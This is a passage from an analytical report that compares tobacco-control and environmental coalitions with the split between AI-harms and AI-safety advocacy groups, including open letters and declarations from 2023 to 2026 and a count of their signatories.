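Philip Morris still gained in ways the table leaves out. The law exempted products already on sale in February 2007 from advance approval, which helps the company that sells the most of them. It also gave the tobacco industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led.

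Myers took the other companies' opposition as a sign that the law was bad for the industry. Their opposition fits the theory of raising rivals' costs equally well, since smaller companies would oppose a law that protected the market leader. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to estimate how total sales and Philip Morris's share would have developed without the law. Both could be right, if the law reduced smoking and also gave Philip Morris a larger share of the remaining market.

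Some health advocates opposed the law to the end. Siegel (2007), a doctor who submitted a statement to the Senate, predicted that the courts would overturn any meaningful advertising limits. Glantz and colleagues objected that the terms were out of date. Advocates had settled them when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and did not reopen them after the Democrats won the 2008 election or after an appeals court upheld a ruling that the companies had broken racketeering law.

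Later events partly support Siegel's scepticism. Cigarette companies challenged the picture warnings, and a court struck them down in 2012. According to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, the FDA issued new ones in 2020, but lawsuits were still delaying them in December 2022. Health groups had won the warnings in Congress, but the companies' lawsuits kept them off packets for over a decade. As a result, the company that had wanted text-only warnings got much of the benefit of them, even though the law required pictures.

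### How well shared beliefs explain the split

Under the advocacy coalition framework, the health groups would count as one coalition, because they agreed about the problem, its cause and the need for government action. But they formed two coalitions and campaigned against each other on the biggest decision they faced.

The framework can explain this only if the groups' views of the industry belong to the policy core. Some wanted fewer people to smoke and would deal with the companies to achieve that, while Glantz and others wanted the companies gone. This difference had no practical effect while the groups were fighting for smoke-free flights, and asking whether they supported stricter rules would not have revealed it, but the offer of a settlement did.

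The case fits better with the framework's claim that opponents reach agreement only in a hurting stalemate, a situation no side can accept. In 1997 the companies were desperate and the national charities were frustrated, but the grassroots groups were winning in towns and could also use the courts, so they had little reason to settle.

Studies that apply the framework to tobacco elsewhere mostly concern fights between health groups and the industry. Breton, Richard and colleagues (2008), in *Health promotion research and practice require sound policy analysis models*, used 39 interviews and 569 newspaper articles to explain how Quebec passed its Tobacco Act in 1998. They credit a crisis over smuggled cigarettes, which gave advocates an opening, and public health agencies that pooled their resources and answered economic objections as well as medical ones. The law's opponents failed to agree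 on a common message. Unity seems to have helped the law's supporters, although one case can't separate its effect from that of the crisis. The framework was designed for domestic policy, so Farquharson (2003), in *Influencing Policy Transnationally*, combines it with research on international campaign networks to study the global tobacco fight.

### The comparison with AI

The tobacco groups had three advantages that AI groups lack: they were fighting one product, the evidence of harm was settled, and the companies were unpopular. *The FCTC Turns 10*, a review of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, notes that the industry is easier to identify and control because it is concentrated in about five companies. The treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. *Public health round-up* reports that in 2019 the head of the World Health Organization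 refused to work with a foundation that Philip Morris International had funded.

AI groups have no such norm. AI Now refuses corporate donations, but some safety advocates have invested in AI companies, worked for them or think the more cautious ones can be trusted. FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. A safety-focused group could therefore regard a private meeting with an AI company as ordinary work, while a harms-focused ally might see it as Myers's critics saw the hotel meeting. The groups would be more likely to fall out over the meeting itself, before anyone knew what it had achieved.

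AI also has uses that many people want, so an agreement with AI companies is less morally compromising than one with tobacco companies. Nobody can make a safe cigarette, so any deal that left the companies in business accepted continuing deaths. Proper testing before release might remove much of the danger from AI models, and a group that negotiates better tests need not accept harm in exchange. This argument applies less to FLI's proposed moratorium on superintelligence, which leaves less room for compromise with companies trying to build it.

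The tobacco case also shows that agreement about harm isn't enough to hold an alliance together. Even if harms-focused and safety-focused groups settled their dispute over extinction, which they sometimes treat as the main obstacle to an alliance, an AI company could still divide them by offering something that some of them valued more than others. Tobacco companies asked for protection from lawsuits. An AI company might ask for similar protection, such as a cap on damages, in exchange for independent audits of its most powerful models. A safety-focused group might accept that deal, but families suing over a chatbot, and the child-safety groups that support them, could not.

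AI groups could prepare for such an offer more easily than the health groups could, because they already know that they disagree. They could agree in advance which rights they won't trade, and promise to tell each other before meeting a company. In 1997 the health groups had no such agreement, and the public learned that Myers was at the talks before most of his allies had been told. AI groups could make these promises without agreeing about extinction, though the promises would be hard to enforce against a group that thought it had a rare chance to win.

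## Case histories: environmental coalitions

Environmental campaigners have often worked with people who had quite different concerns, including coal companies, trade unions and neighbourhood groups. Their history is therefore closer to that of the harms-focused and safety-focused AI groups than the history of the tobacco fight, in which the health groups agreed that smoking kills.

### Clean air and dirty coal

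Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A utility could meet this limit without a scrubber by buying low-sulphur coal, most of it from the West. Eastern mines, which produced much of the high-sulphur coal, stood to lose customers.

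In 1976 the Sierra Club and two chapters of the Navajo Tribe asked the EPA to require a 90% cut in sulfur dioxide emissions from coal-fired power plants. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new plants to reduce their emissions by a percentage of what untreated fuel would have produced, so buying cleaner coal was no longer enough (*Sierra Club v. Costle*, D.C. Cir. 1981).

Yandle later used this law as an example of bootleggers and Baptists, but the fullest account of the alliance is *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler. The book describes how eastern coal producers abandoned their usual allies, the utilities, and supported compulsory scrubbing. If every new plant needed a scrubber, a utility in Ohio had little reason to pay for coal from Wyoming. A Sierra Club lawyer even complained that the 1971 rule made it hard for high-sulphur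 coal to find buyers.

The allies fell out when the EPA had to turn the law into a rule. Some of its officials wanted to lower the ceiling to 0.55 pounds and let utilities choose how to reach it. The share of sulphur dioxide a plant must remove to meet a ceiling is

removal = 1 − (ceiling ÷ emissions from the untreated coal)

The table applies this to three kinds of coal. The last column shows the rule the EPA adopted in 1979. It kept the 1.2-pound ceiling and also required plants to remove 90%, or as little as 70% if that brought their emissions below 0.6 pounds.

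| Emissions from the untreated coal (pounds per million BTU) | 1971 rule | Proposed 0.55 ceiling | 1979 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 86% | 85% |
| 10 | 88% | 94.5% | 90% |

Washing the coal and scrubbing its exhaust could together remove about 90% of the sulfur. A ceiling of 0.55 pounds would therefore have shut out any coal above 5.5 pounds, including the dirtiest eastern coal. The 1979 rule kept that coal in the market and made users of clean western coal install equipment they had not needed before.

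The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981) reports that the National Coal Association, Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia and eventually President Carter got involved before the EPA decided on its emissions rule for new coal-fired plants. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) then sued, arguing that political pressure had kept the emissions ceiling high. The coal association joined the case on the other side. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 1981.

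Environmentalists and coal producers both wanted scrubbers, but they never agreed on how clean the air should be. Once Congress required a percentage reduction in emissions, the coal producers had what they wanted and no reason to support the environmentalists' other goals.

Ackerman and Hassler thought the public had paid heavily for the alliance. In a passage that Brady (1982) quotes in a review of *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, they concluded that the decision would cost "tens of billions of dollars" to achieve goals that could be reached more cheaply by other means. Washing coal, for example, removes 20% to 40% of the sulphur at much lower cost than scrubbing. According to Reason's *Political Pollution*, they also argued that expensive rules for new plants would encourage utilities to keep old, dirtier ones running, which would raise emissions in some of the most polluted areas.

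Lowell Smith, an EPA official, and Russell Randle, a former EPA staff member, disputed this in a private capacity in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, a reply to the article on which the book was based. They objected that most of the criticism applied to a stricter rule that the EPA had proposed in 1978 and then dropped. The EPA projected that emissions in 1995 would be 14% lower nationally under the 1979 rule than under the 1971 rule, and lower in every region. But the projected reduction in the Midwest was only 3%, and it depended on a cheaper kind of scrubber that utilities had only just begun to build.

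Later evidence favours the critics on old plants. The law professor Richard Revesz and the lawyer Jack Lienke found that utilities kept exempt coal plants running for decades longer than legislators had expected, causing hundreds of thousands of deaths, according to NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*. The exemption was the main problem and would have existed even without the scrubber rule, but the rule made new plants more expensive, which gave utilities another reason to keep old ones running.

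### The 1990 letter to the Group of Ten

The largest environmental organisations had their own alliance. Leaders of nine of them first met in January 1981 because they feared that President Reagan would weaken environmental law, according to EBSCO's *The Group of Ten Meets for the First Time*. These organisations could lobby Congress and sue the government. Smaller groups, many of them in Black, Hispanic and Native American communities, confronted polluters directly with petitions, rallies and sit-ins.

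In March 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project, a community group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, sent the Group of Ten environmental organisations a letter signed by about 100 community, religious, union and academic figures. The signatories accused the organisations of "racist and exclusionary practices" (Southwest Organizing Project, 1990). They wrote that the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument that took in 13,000 acres of the Pueblo of Acoma's ancestral land, and that the Nature Conservancy and the National Audubon Society had opposed sheep grazing by a Hispanic cooperative project in one of the poorest parts of the country. They also objected to donations from companies such as Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management, and to campaigns that closed workplaces without consulting the workers.

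They called on the organisations to stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days, until people from those communities made up 35% to 40% of the organisations' staff. They also demanded that the organisations stop fundraising there until the two sides had met, and provide a list of their staff of non-European descent with salaries and positions. They ended the letter, however, by saying they hoped to work together.

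Richard Moore, who led the project, had other reasons for writing the letter. When he asked to take part in Earth Day, the organisers told him that polluted groundwater, uranium mining and sewage smells were not relevant, according to High Country News. *Letter of intent*, a later reply in the magazine to its coverage, rejected the idea that people of colour had merely asked to join the environmental movement. The original letter was meant to persuade environmentalists to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice.

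Responses to the letter depended heavily on who received it. Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's director, was irritated at first. But he had been trying to persuade a reluctant board to fund communities fighting toxic waste, and he realised that the letter could help. One board member had protested that Fischer was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization". In 1991 Fischer and the director of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) attended a summit of 650 environmentalists, nearly all people of colour, where they listened to three hours of criticism and had three minutes to reply. The next year Fischer invited people of colour to carry out a "friendly takeover" of the Sierra Club, and he left the organisation the same year.

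By contrast, Brent Blackwelder, a former president of Friends of the Earth, told High Country News that the letter's writers had not realised that his organisation already put social justice at the centre of its work.

By 2010 the Sierra Club had an environmental-justice programme with 12 organisers, most of them people of colour, and a budget of about $1 million a year. According to High Country News, no other large environmental group had a substantial staff for this work. The club's members and leaders were still mostly white, and the programme did not end disputes with communities of colour. In 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council symbolically banned the Sierra Club from its land for helping to close a power station that bought the tribe's coal, even though some leading campaigners against coal were Hopi or Navajo.

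Other large groups had a practical reason to change. In the 1990s, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson joined Florida's sugar industry in campaigning against a proposed tax on it, and voters rejected the tax. Scientific American's *Out of the Wilderness* describes the defeat as a wake-up call for the Audubon Society and the Nature Conservancy, which began to spend much more on working with minority groups. An AI company could likewise offer jobs or a data centre to communities that neither kind of AI group had consulted.

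### Companies and environmental groups on climate

The scrubber rule had required utilities to use a particular kind of solution. In 1990 the EDF joined an electricity executive, Jim Rogers, and the first President Bush's White House in supporting cap and trade for sulphur dioxide instead. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell, so each company decides whether to cut its own pollution or pay others to cut theirs. Emissions fell faster and at lower cost than expected. Skocpol (2013) argues in *Naming the Problem* that this success made cap and trade the favourite model of professional environmentalists.

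The political scientist Theda Skocpol studied the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which companies and large environmental groups announced in January 2007. It came to include more than two dozen company heads. Members paid $100,000 a year, and their chief executives took part in long negotiations over which industries would receive free emissions permits. Bartosiewicz and Miley, two journalists who interviewed participants, count 32 members by the end of 2008.

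The partnership published its plan in January 2009. In June the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill to cap carbon emissions. The partners expected the companies to bring Republican votes in the Senate, but no Republican senator would support any version, and the Democratic leader gave up in July 2010.

Skocpol blames the failure partly on unequal bargaining. A company could negotiate a bill that suited it while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill, but the environmental groups could not publicly demand tougher terms without breaking up the partnership. They also needed a law more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions on free permits.

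The partnership also had no strong movement outside Washington. Skocpol compares it with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that spent $47 million supporting health reform over about the same period. Its steering members also contributed at least $100,000 each in cash, with exceptions for some small minority-led groups, but they agreed on detailed principles and organised in dozens of states. Late in the campaign, the coalition gave up its main demand, a public insurance plan, and kept pressing Congress to pass the rest. Climate campaigners spent far more on advertising, but in May 2009 only 24% of voters told pollsters that they understood the term "cap and trade".

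Eric Pooley, a journalist who had written a book on the climate campaign and then joined the EDF, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He argued that the partnership was only one part of the strategy and the main reason the bill had passed the House. The campaigners had also sought alliances with unions, churches and veterans, but these had been weaker than they hoped. Some groups with large local networks stayed out because they disliked the bill. Friends of the Earth opposed it, saying it "perpetuates toxic hot spots".

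Others put less weight on strategy of any kind. The economist who wrote Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) had earlier found, with a co-author, that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment was rising. The writer Joe Romm argued that President Obama could have pushed the bill through the Senate with 51 votes. Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had already voted to rule out that procedure.

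Her comparison can't show how much difference a broader coalition would have made, because health reform was an old priority of the Democratic Party, while climate policy divided coal-state Democrats from coastal ones. But her point about unequal bargaining doesn't depend on why the bill failed, and Pooley doesn't really answer it.

Evidence also suggests that business supporters have less influence on legislation than business opponents. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode compared companies' lobbying on the bill with how much each stood to gain or lose. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary of their 2019 study, reports that the expected winners outspent the expected losers but had less effect. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. The figures depend on their model, but the direction of the result suggests that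 the partnership's members could not have offset the opposition just by spending more.

Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, questions the assumption that companies preferred market-based rules to no new law. Some may have joined environmental coalitions to shape a law they expected to pass anyway. An AI group that drafts a bill with a large developer would face the same uncertainty about its partner's motives, and would bargain better if it kept the right to publicly demand more.

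### Unions and opponents of carbon trading

Alliances between unions and environmentalists have lasted longer than the climate partnership, though they often break down over particular projects. In 2006 the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded the BlueGreen Alliance to promote jobs in clean industry, and other unions and environmental groups later joined. The alliance survived the defeat of the climate bill, but the Laborers' union left in 2012 because several other member groups opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which would have given the union's workers jobs.

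Unions can also take the industry's side. In a 1970s case over Ohio's coal industry, a district of the United Mine Workers intervened for some 16,000 miners whose jobs were at risk (Environmental Law Reporter, 1979). Which side a union takes seems to depend on whether an environmental measure creates work for its own members. Steelworkers can make parts for wind turbines, but Ohio miners couldn't benefit from a switch to western coal.

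Environmental-justice groups, which fight pollution in poor and minority communities, had more in common with the large environmental organisations than the unions did. Both kinds of environmental group wanted to reduce greenhouse gases, but they fell out over the carbon market that California planned under its 2006 climate law and that the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) supported.

Carbon trading can leave local pollution unchanged around the factories where cuts are most expensive. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the state wants to reduce the total by 40 tonnes. Factory A can cut emissions for $10 a tonne and factory B for $50. If each must cut 20 tonnes, the total cost is $1,200. If they can trade, A cuts all 40 tonnes for $400, and B pays A for permits. The climate benefits equally either way, but factories that burn fuel also release soot and other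 pollutants. Under trading, people living near B go on breathing the same air, and if B is in a poor neighbourhood, they may reasonably feel that the $800 is saved by leaving their air polluted.

In 2009 environmental-justice groups sued the state over its plan. A judge ruled in 2011 that officials had not properly studied the alternatives, so they did another analysis and kept the market. Whether the groups' fears came true is still disputed. USC Dornsife's *Not So Clear* (2024), a response to an economic study of the question, calls the effects on environmental justice "an unsettled empirical question".

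These cases do not fit well with the idea that groups ally when their beliefs are close. The Steelworkers and the Sierra Club had different main concerns, but each could gain from the same programme. The environmental-justice groups and the EDF agreed about the danger of climate change, but the EDF's preferred policy might have left those groups' neighbourhoods no better off. Defenders of advocacy coalition theory could fairly reply that whose welfare comes first is itself a policy core belief. But then asking AI groups how worried they are about a danger will not show whether they would accept the same law.

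### The 1990 dispute and the AI dispute

The two disputes are quite similar on funding. The 1990 signatories thought that corporate donors made the large groups answerable to polluters. AI Now could make a similar complaint about FLI because an FLI co-founder invested early in AI companies. But the AI harms groups have wealthy supporters too, such as the Ford Foundation, so the difference in resources is probably smaller than in 1990.

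Race and class divided the two sides of the environmental movement more visibly than they divide AI harms and AI safety groups. Three of the National Audubon Society's 315 staff were Black in 1990, according to National Geographic's *The Activists Fighting Against the Exclusionary History of the Environmental Movement*. In AI, race has mainly come up in arguments about which harms matter, such as biased lending or mistaken arrests. The class divide is more similar. Moore's complaint about the Earth Day organisers resembles the resentment that safety advocates can cause when they call local worries about data centres' water use exaggerated. The advocates may be right about the water, but people who are told their problem is trivial are unlikely to join the advocates' campaigns.

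The environmental conflict between present and future victims only partly resembled the one in AI. The 1990 dispute was largely about wild places and the people who lived or worked near them. Both kinds of damage were already happening, and nobody doubted that mines poisoned water or that logging destroyed forests. Harms-focused and safety-focused AI groups, by contrast, disagree about whether one of the dangers is real. The dispute over carbon trading is a better parallel because it set a worldwide benefit, much of it in the future, against cleaner local air now. But both sides of that dispute accepted the science of climate change.

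Access to officials was very unequal in 1990, when the Group of Ten had lobbyists and lawyers in Washington and the signatories mostly did not. In AI, both sides have access, harms groups through organisations such as the Leadership Conference and EPIC, and safety groups through organisations such as ControlAI. The people with the least access now are probably local opponents of data centres and families harmed by chatbots, who may belong to neither side.

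The environmental and AI cases differ most clearly in what one side accuses the other of doing. The 1990 signatories accused environmental groups of supporting laws that took land and of opposing people's livelihoods. Harms-focused AI groups mainly accuse safety-focused groups of drawing attention away from present harms, which is harder to prove and does less direct damage. If a safety-focused group helped pass a federal law that cancelled state protections against discrimination, the harms-focused side would have a grievance much more like the Pueblo of Acoma's.

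The Sierra Club could answer part of the 1990 letter by hiring and funding organisers, without anyone changing their mind about nature. An AI safety group could also hire civil rights lawyers or fund work on biased lending, which might build more trust than another debate about extinction. But the Sierra Club took about twenty years to build a programme of 12 organisers, and many safety advocates think catastrophe could come much sooner, so they may be reluctant to put money and time into a partnership that would take so long to develop.

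## Joint letters and declarations on AI, 2023 to 2026

AI harms groups and AI safety groups conducted much of their dispute through open letters, as community groups did when they wrote to the Group of Ten in 1990. More recently, some of them have signed the same letters. The texts and signature lists are public.

### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not stop. The letter shows 31,810 signatures. The signatories warned about losing control of "nonhuman minds", but they also wanted ordinary regulation, including audits, liability for harm and labels on synthetic media.

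The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The researchers who wrote the paper rejected the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

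They published a joint reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development (DAIR, 2023). They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it makes software seem responsible for its actions, when its builders are responsible. They traced the letter to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people in the distant future, which they called a dangerous ideology.

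Yet they agreed that companies should label synthetic media and that unelected technology leaders should not decide AI's future. They added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money should not decide it either, and that immigrants under automated surveillance, gig workers and artists should have a say.

The two sides therefore shared several demands but disagreed about the reasons for them. Stix and Maas had advised the camps to agree on measures and leave their reasons aside. But FLI wrote its reasons into the letter, so nobody could sign it to support the audits without also endorsing the warning about nonhuman minds.

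In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement on extinction risk from AI, which proposed no policy that groups could jointly support. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among the signatories.

The list of signatories made critics suspicious. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn* reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal and chief adviser to AI Now, mocked it as technology leaders overpromising their product. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that it would be reckless to address only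 present harms and also reckless to ignore them.

AI safety groups took the executives' signatures as evidence that the danger was real, since the people building AI admitted it, while AI harms groups took them as evidence that the warning was good for business.

### Two letters in one week

AI harms groups and AI safety groups were already diverging in October 2023, but on 25 October Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute sent leaders in Congress a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They rejected the "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophe, and asked for federal licences covering both general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

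Five days later, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about his upcoming summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the coordinators as the data campaign Connected by Data, Britain's Trades Union Congress and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The signatories included the AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Mozilla and AI Now.

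They objected that the summit was a closed event about "remote" existential risks, and that the companies that built the systems were shaping the rules. They listed harms that people already suffer, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or a loan because of a postcode. They argued that dealing with present risks would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not deny that future risks exist.

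Much of this complaint was about who was invited. In a separate statement, reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also warned against treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts. A host can fix this by inviting other people, without first settling how likely human extinction is.

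### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 FLI released another very short text, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. The requirement for public buy-in partly answered the complaint from 2023 that a few experts and executives were deciding for everyone else.

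The supporters were politically much more diverse than before. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the evangelical leader Walter Kim. CBS News described Bannon's inclusion as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement. Neither source names Altman, Hassabis or Amodei as a supporter. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter soon after the launch, and the total later passed 134,000.

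FLI had gathered supporters from both parties and several professions, but its announcement named nobody from the harms-focused groups AI Now, EPIC or the Leadership Conference, even though it mentioned job losses and civil liberties before extinction.

### The New Orleans meeting and the Pro-Human Declaration

FLI made a more direct attempt in January 2026, when it gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they arrived. Church leaders and conservative academics attended alongside trade unionists and supporters of Bernie Sanders.

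FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, said companies tend to dominate such events because of their size and money. By contrast, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed FLI's earlier principles for AI research in 2017. Leaving the companies out avoided critics' main objection to the extinction statement.

At least 94% of participants approved each position in the declaration. FLI chose the guests, and the final text presumably left out ideas that met strong resistance, which makes the high approval less impressive. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the text but could not attend.

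FLI published the result on 4 March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles in five sections.

| Section | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence without consensus and public support; off-switches for powerful systems |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots for increased suicidal thoughts; labels on AI-generated content |
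| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Rights to see, correct and delete personal data; no legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

Much of the declaration would suit a group focused on AI harms. Critics of the pause letter had complained that it ignored the concentration of power, and the declaration has a section on it. Whittaker, who had mocked the extinction statement, endorsed the declaration as an individual.

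But none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, race or policing. The 2023 letter to Sunak included unfair loan decisions and predictive policing among its main examples, and the Lawyers' Committee's proposed AI Civil Rights Act begins with discrimination. Leaving these topics out may have made it easier for conservatives to sign, although the organisers have not given that as a reason.

AI Now, EPIC, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Leadership Conference are all missing from the list of organisations that endorsed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). At least two of them knew about the project. The meeting's programme, which contains a draft of the declaration, lists Calli Schroeder of EPIC and Ranya Ahmed of the ACLU as participants. Some safety-focused organisations are missing too. Staff of the Center for AI Safety, ARI and the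 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of losing control of AI, endorsed the declaration only in their own names.

### A workers' letter and a conservative alliance

The letter that the Economic Policy Institute and its partners sent to Congress that spring focused on the concerns of AI harms groups. Its signatories described how employers' use of AI could lead to discrimination, invasions of privacy and economic insecurity. They asked a House Democratic commission on AI to follow the lead of members who understood labour protections, and wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The letter doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, but its 42 signatories included ARI, Encode and FLI, which signed late.

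On 23 March 2026 conservative groups including the Family Policy Alliance, the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies launched their own alliance, the Alliance for a Better Future, which wants stronger rules on AI and children's online safety. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reports that it planned to spend at least eight figures on lobbying and advertising in 2026. Two Heritage staff members had been in New Orleans, but Heritage did not sign the declaration. It instead joined other conservative organisations in a coalition that required far more commitment than a signature.

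### Counting the signatories

The declaration's list of organisations has more than 250 entries, but anyone can apply to join it, and it includes a travel blog, several consultancies and some duplicates. The count below therefore covers only the first 50 entries, which include most of the well-known organisations. It also covers all 42 signatories of the workers' letter.

Each organisation appears once, under its main concern. Unions and groups that mainly represent workers count as labour, even if they also campaign on AI harms. General consumer, civil rights and democracy groups count as harms-focused because their AI work mostly concerns present harms. Think tanks and campaign groups that openly identify with the left or right form a separate category, unless another category fits them better.

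| Main concern | Declaration (first 50) | Workers' letter (all 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Harms-focused | 17 | 12 |
| Safety-focused | 12 | 3 |
| Labour | 3 | 19 |
| Faith | 4 | 2 |
| Openly left or right | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 12 | 4 |

Some classification decisions were close. Humans First counts as safety-focused because it grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, although it later became a conservative organisation. Moving the two Common Cause entries and three consumer groups that Ralph Nader founded to "other" would reduce the number of harms-focused groups in the declaration from 17 to 12.

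The two texts attracted different kinds of harms-focused groups. Of the 17 that signed the declaration, five work mainly on children and young people, and none is a national civil rights organisation. Four national civil rights organisations signed the workers' letter: the Leadership Conference, the National Action Network, the National Women's Law Center and the National Partnership for Women & Families. Only seven organisations signed both texts: FLI, Encode, Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the investor group Open MIC and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy.

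The Leadership Conference signed the workers' letter with ARI and Encode, which are safety-focused groups. Its absence from the declaration is therefore more likely due to the text, the organiser or the other signatories than to a general refusal to work with such groups.

### What a signature costs

Signing takes so little effort that a list of signatories can include names that don't belong. Soon after the pause letter appeared, its list included Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and China's president, Xi Jinping, neither of whom had signed. FLI then began to verify new names, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In 2026 FLI told journalists that the AFL-CIO had signed the declaration, then had to correct this because only the federation's Tech Institute had signed.

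The American Federation of Teachers took some risk with its members by appearing beside Bannon. But the superintelligence statement commits its signatories to little, because it omits the details that allies would quarrel over. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". A bill has to include such details, and California's SB 1047 divided the harms-focused groups.

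When signing is this easy, a refusal is better evidence than a signature of whether a group would campaign jointly with the other side. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of 100 groups would do so, and that 36 of those 40 sign a declaration, along with 36 of the other 60. Half of the signatories would then campaign jointly, compared with 40% of all the groups, but only four of the 28 non-signatories would, or 14%. This inference works only for groups that had a chance to sign. EPIC and the ACLU appear to have had one, so their absence from the list of signatories probably means more than Public Citizen's presence on it, though their staff may have attended without the authority to commit them.

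### Do broad alliances hide conflict?

Some safety advocates object to what they call conflationary alliances, in which people unite behind a word they understand differently, such as "pro-human". Stix and Maas had the same worry about vague wording.

The objection applies especially to a ban on superintelligence. Enforcing one might require limits on who may own large numbers of advanced chips and an international agreement that includes China. People are unlikely to accept such measures unless they believe that companies could soon build something nobody can control. A campaign about jobs or children does not make that case, so FLI could gain many supporters for its declaration and then lose them over the policy it considers most important. The civil rights groups face a similar risk, because they could help build a movement that has left discrimination out of its programme.

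One reply is that both kinds of harm come from the same few powerful companies that answer to nobody, so groups that want to restrain those companies can work together without first agreeing about what AI will become. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress holds a version of this view. His biography in the New Orleans programme says that everyone worried about AI is on the same side and that the tension between "ethics" and "safety" harms both.

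Weingarten replied that the differences are not hidden. She described the declaration as a way to coordinate political opponents, and thought lawmakers would find it harder to ignore teachers, other unions, churches and some conservatives together than teachers alone. Javorsky kept hearing participants say that if they got AI wrong, they would have no chance to argue about other issues.

These replies work better for some of the declaration's principles than for others. People can support developer liability and tests for suicidal thoughts without agreeing about superintelligence. But a strict review of advanced systems before companies develop them could favour the largest companies, as a costly licence could, and so conflict with the principle against monopolies. The declaration does not rank its principles, so its signatories have yet to decide which would take priority.

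The clearest recent failure of a broad alliance had little to do with AI policy. In March 2026 Humans First held a meeting in a New York church where Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, appeared with Jeremy Ornstein, who came from the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later Humans First became an organisation for "grassroots conservatives", led by the Trump ally Amy Kremer. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that mixing left and right "was a great idea" in theory but that the two sides used different language and worked in completely different ways.

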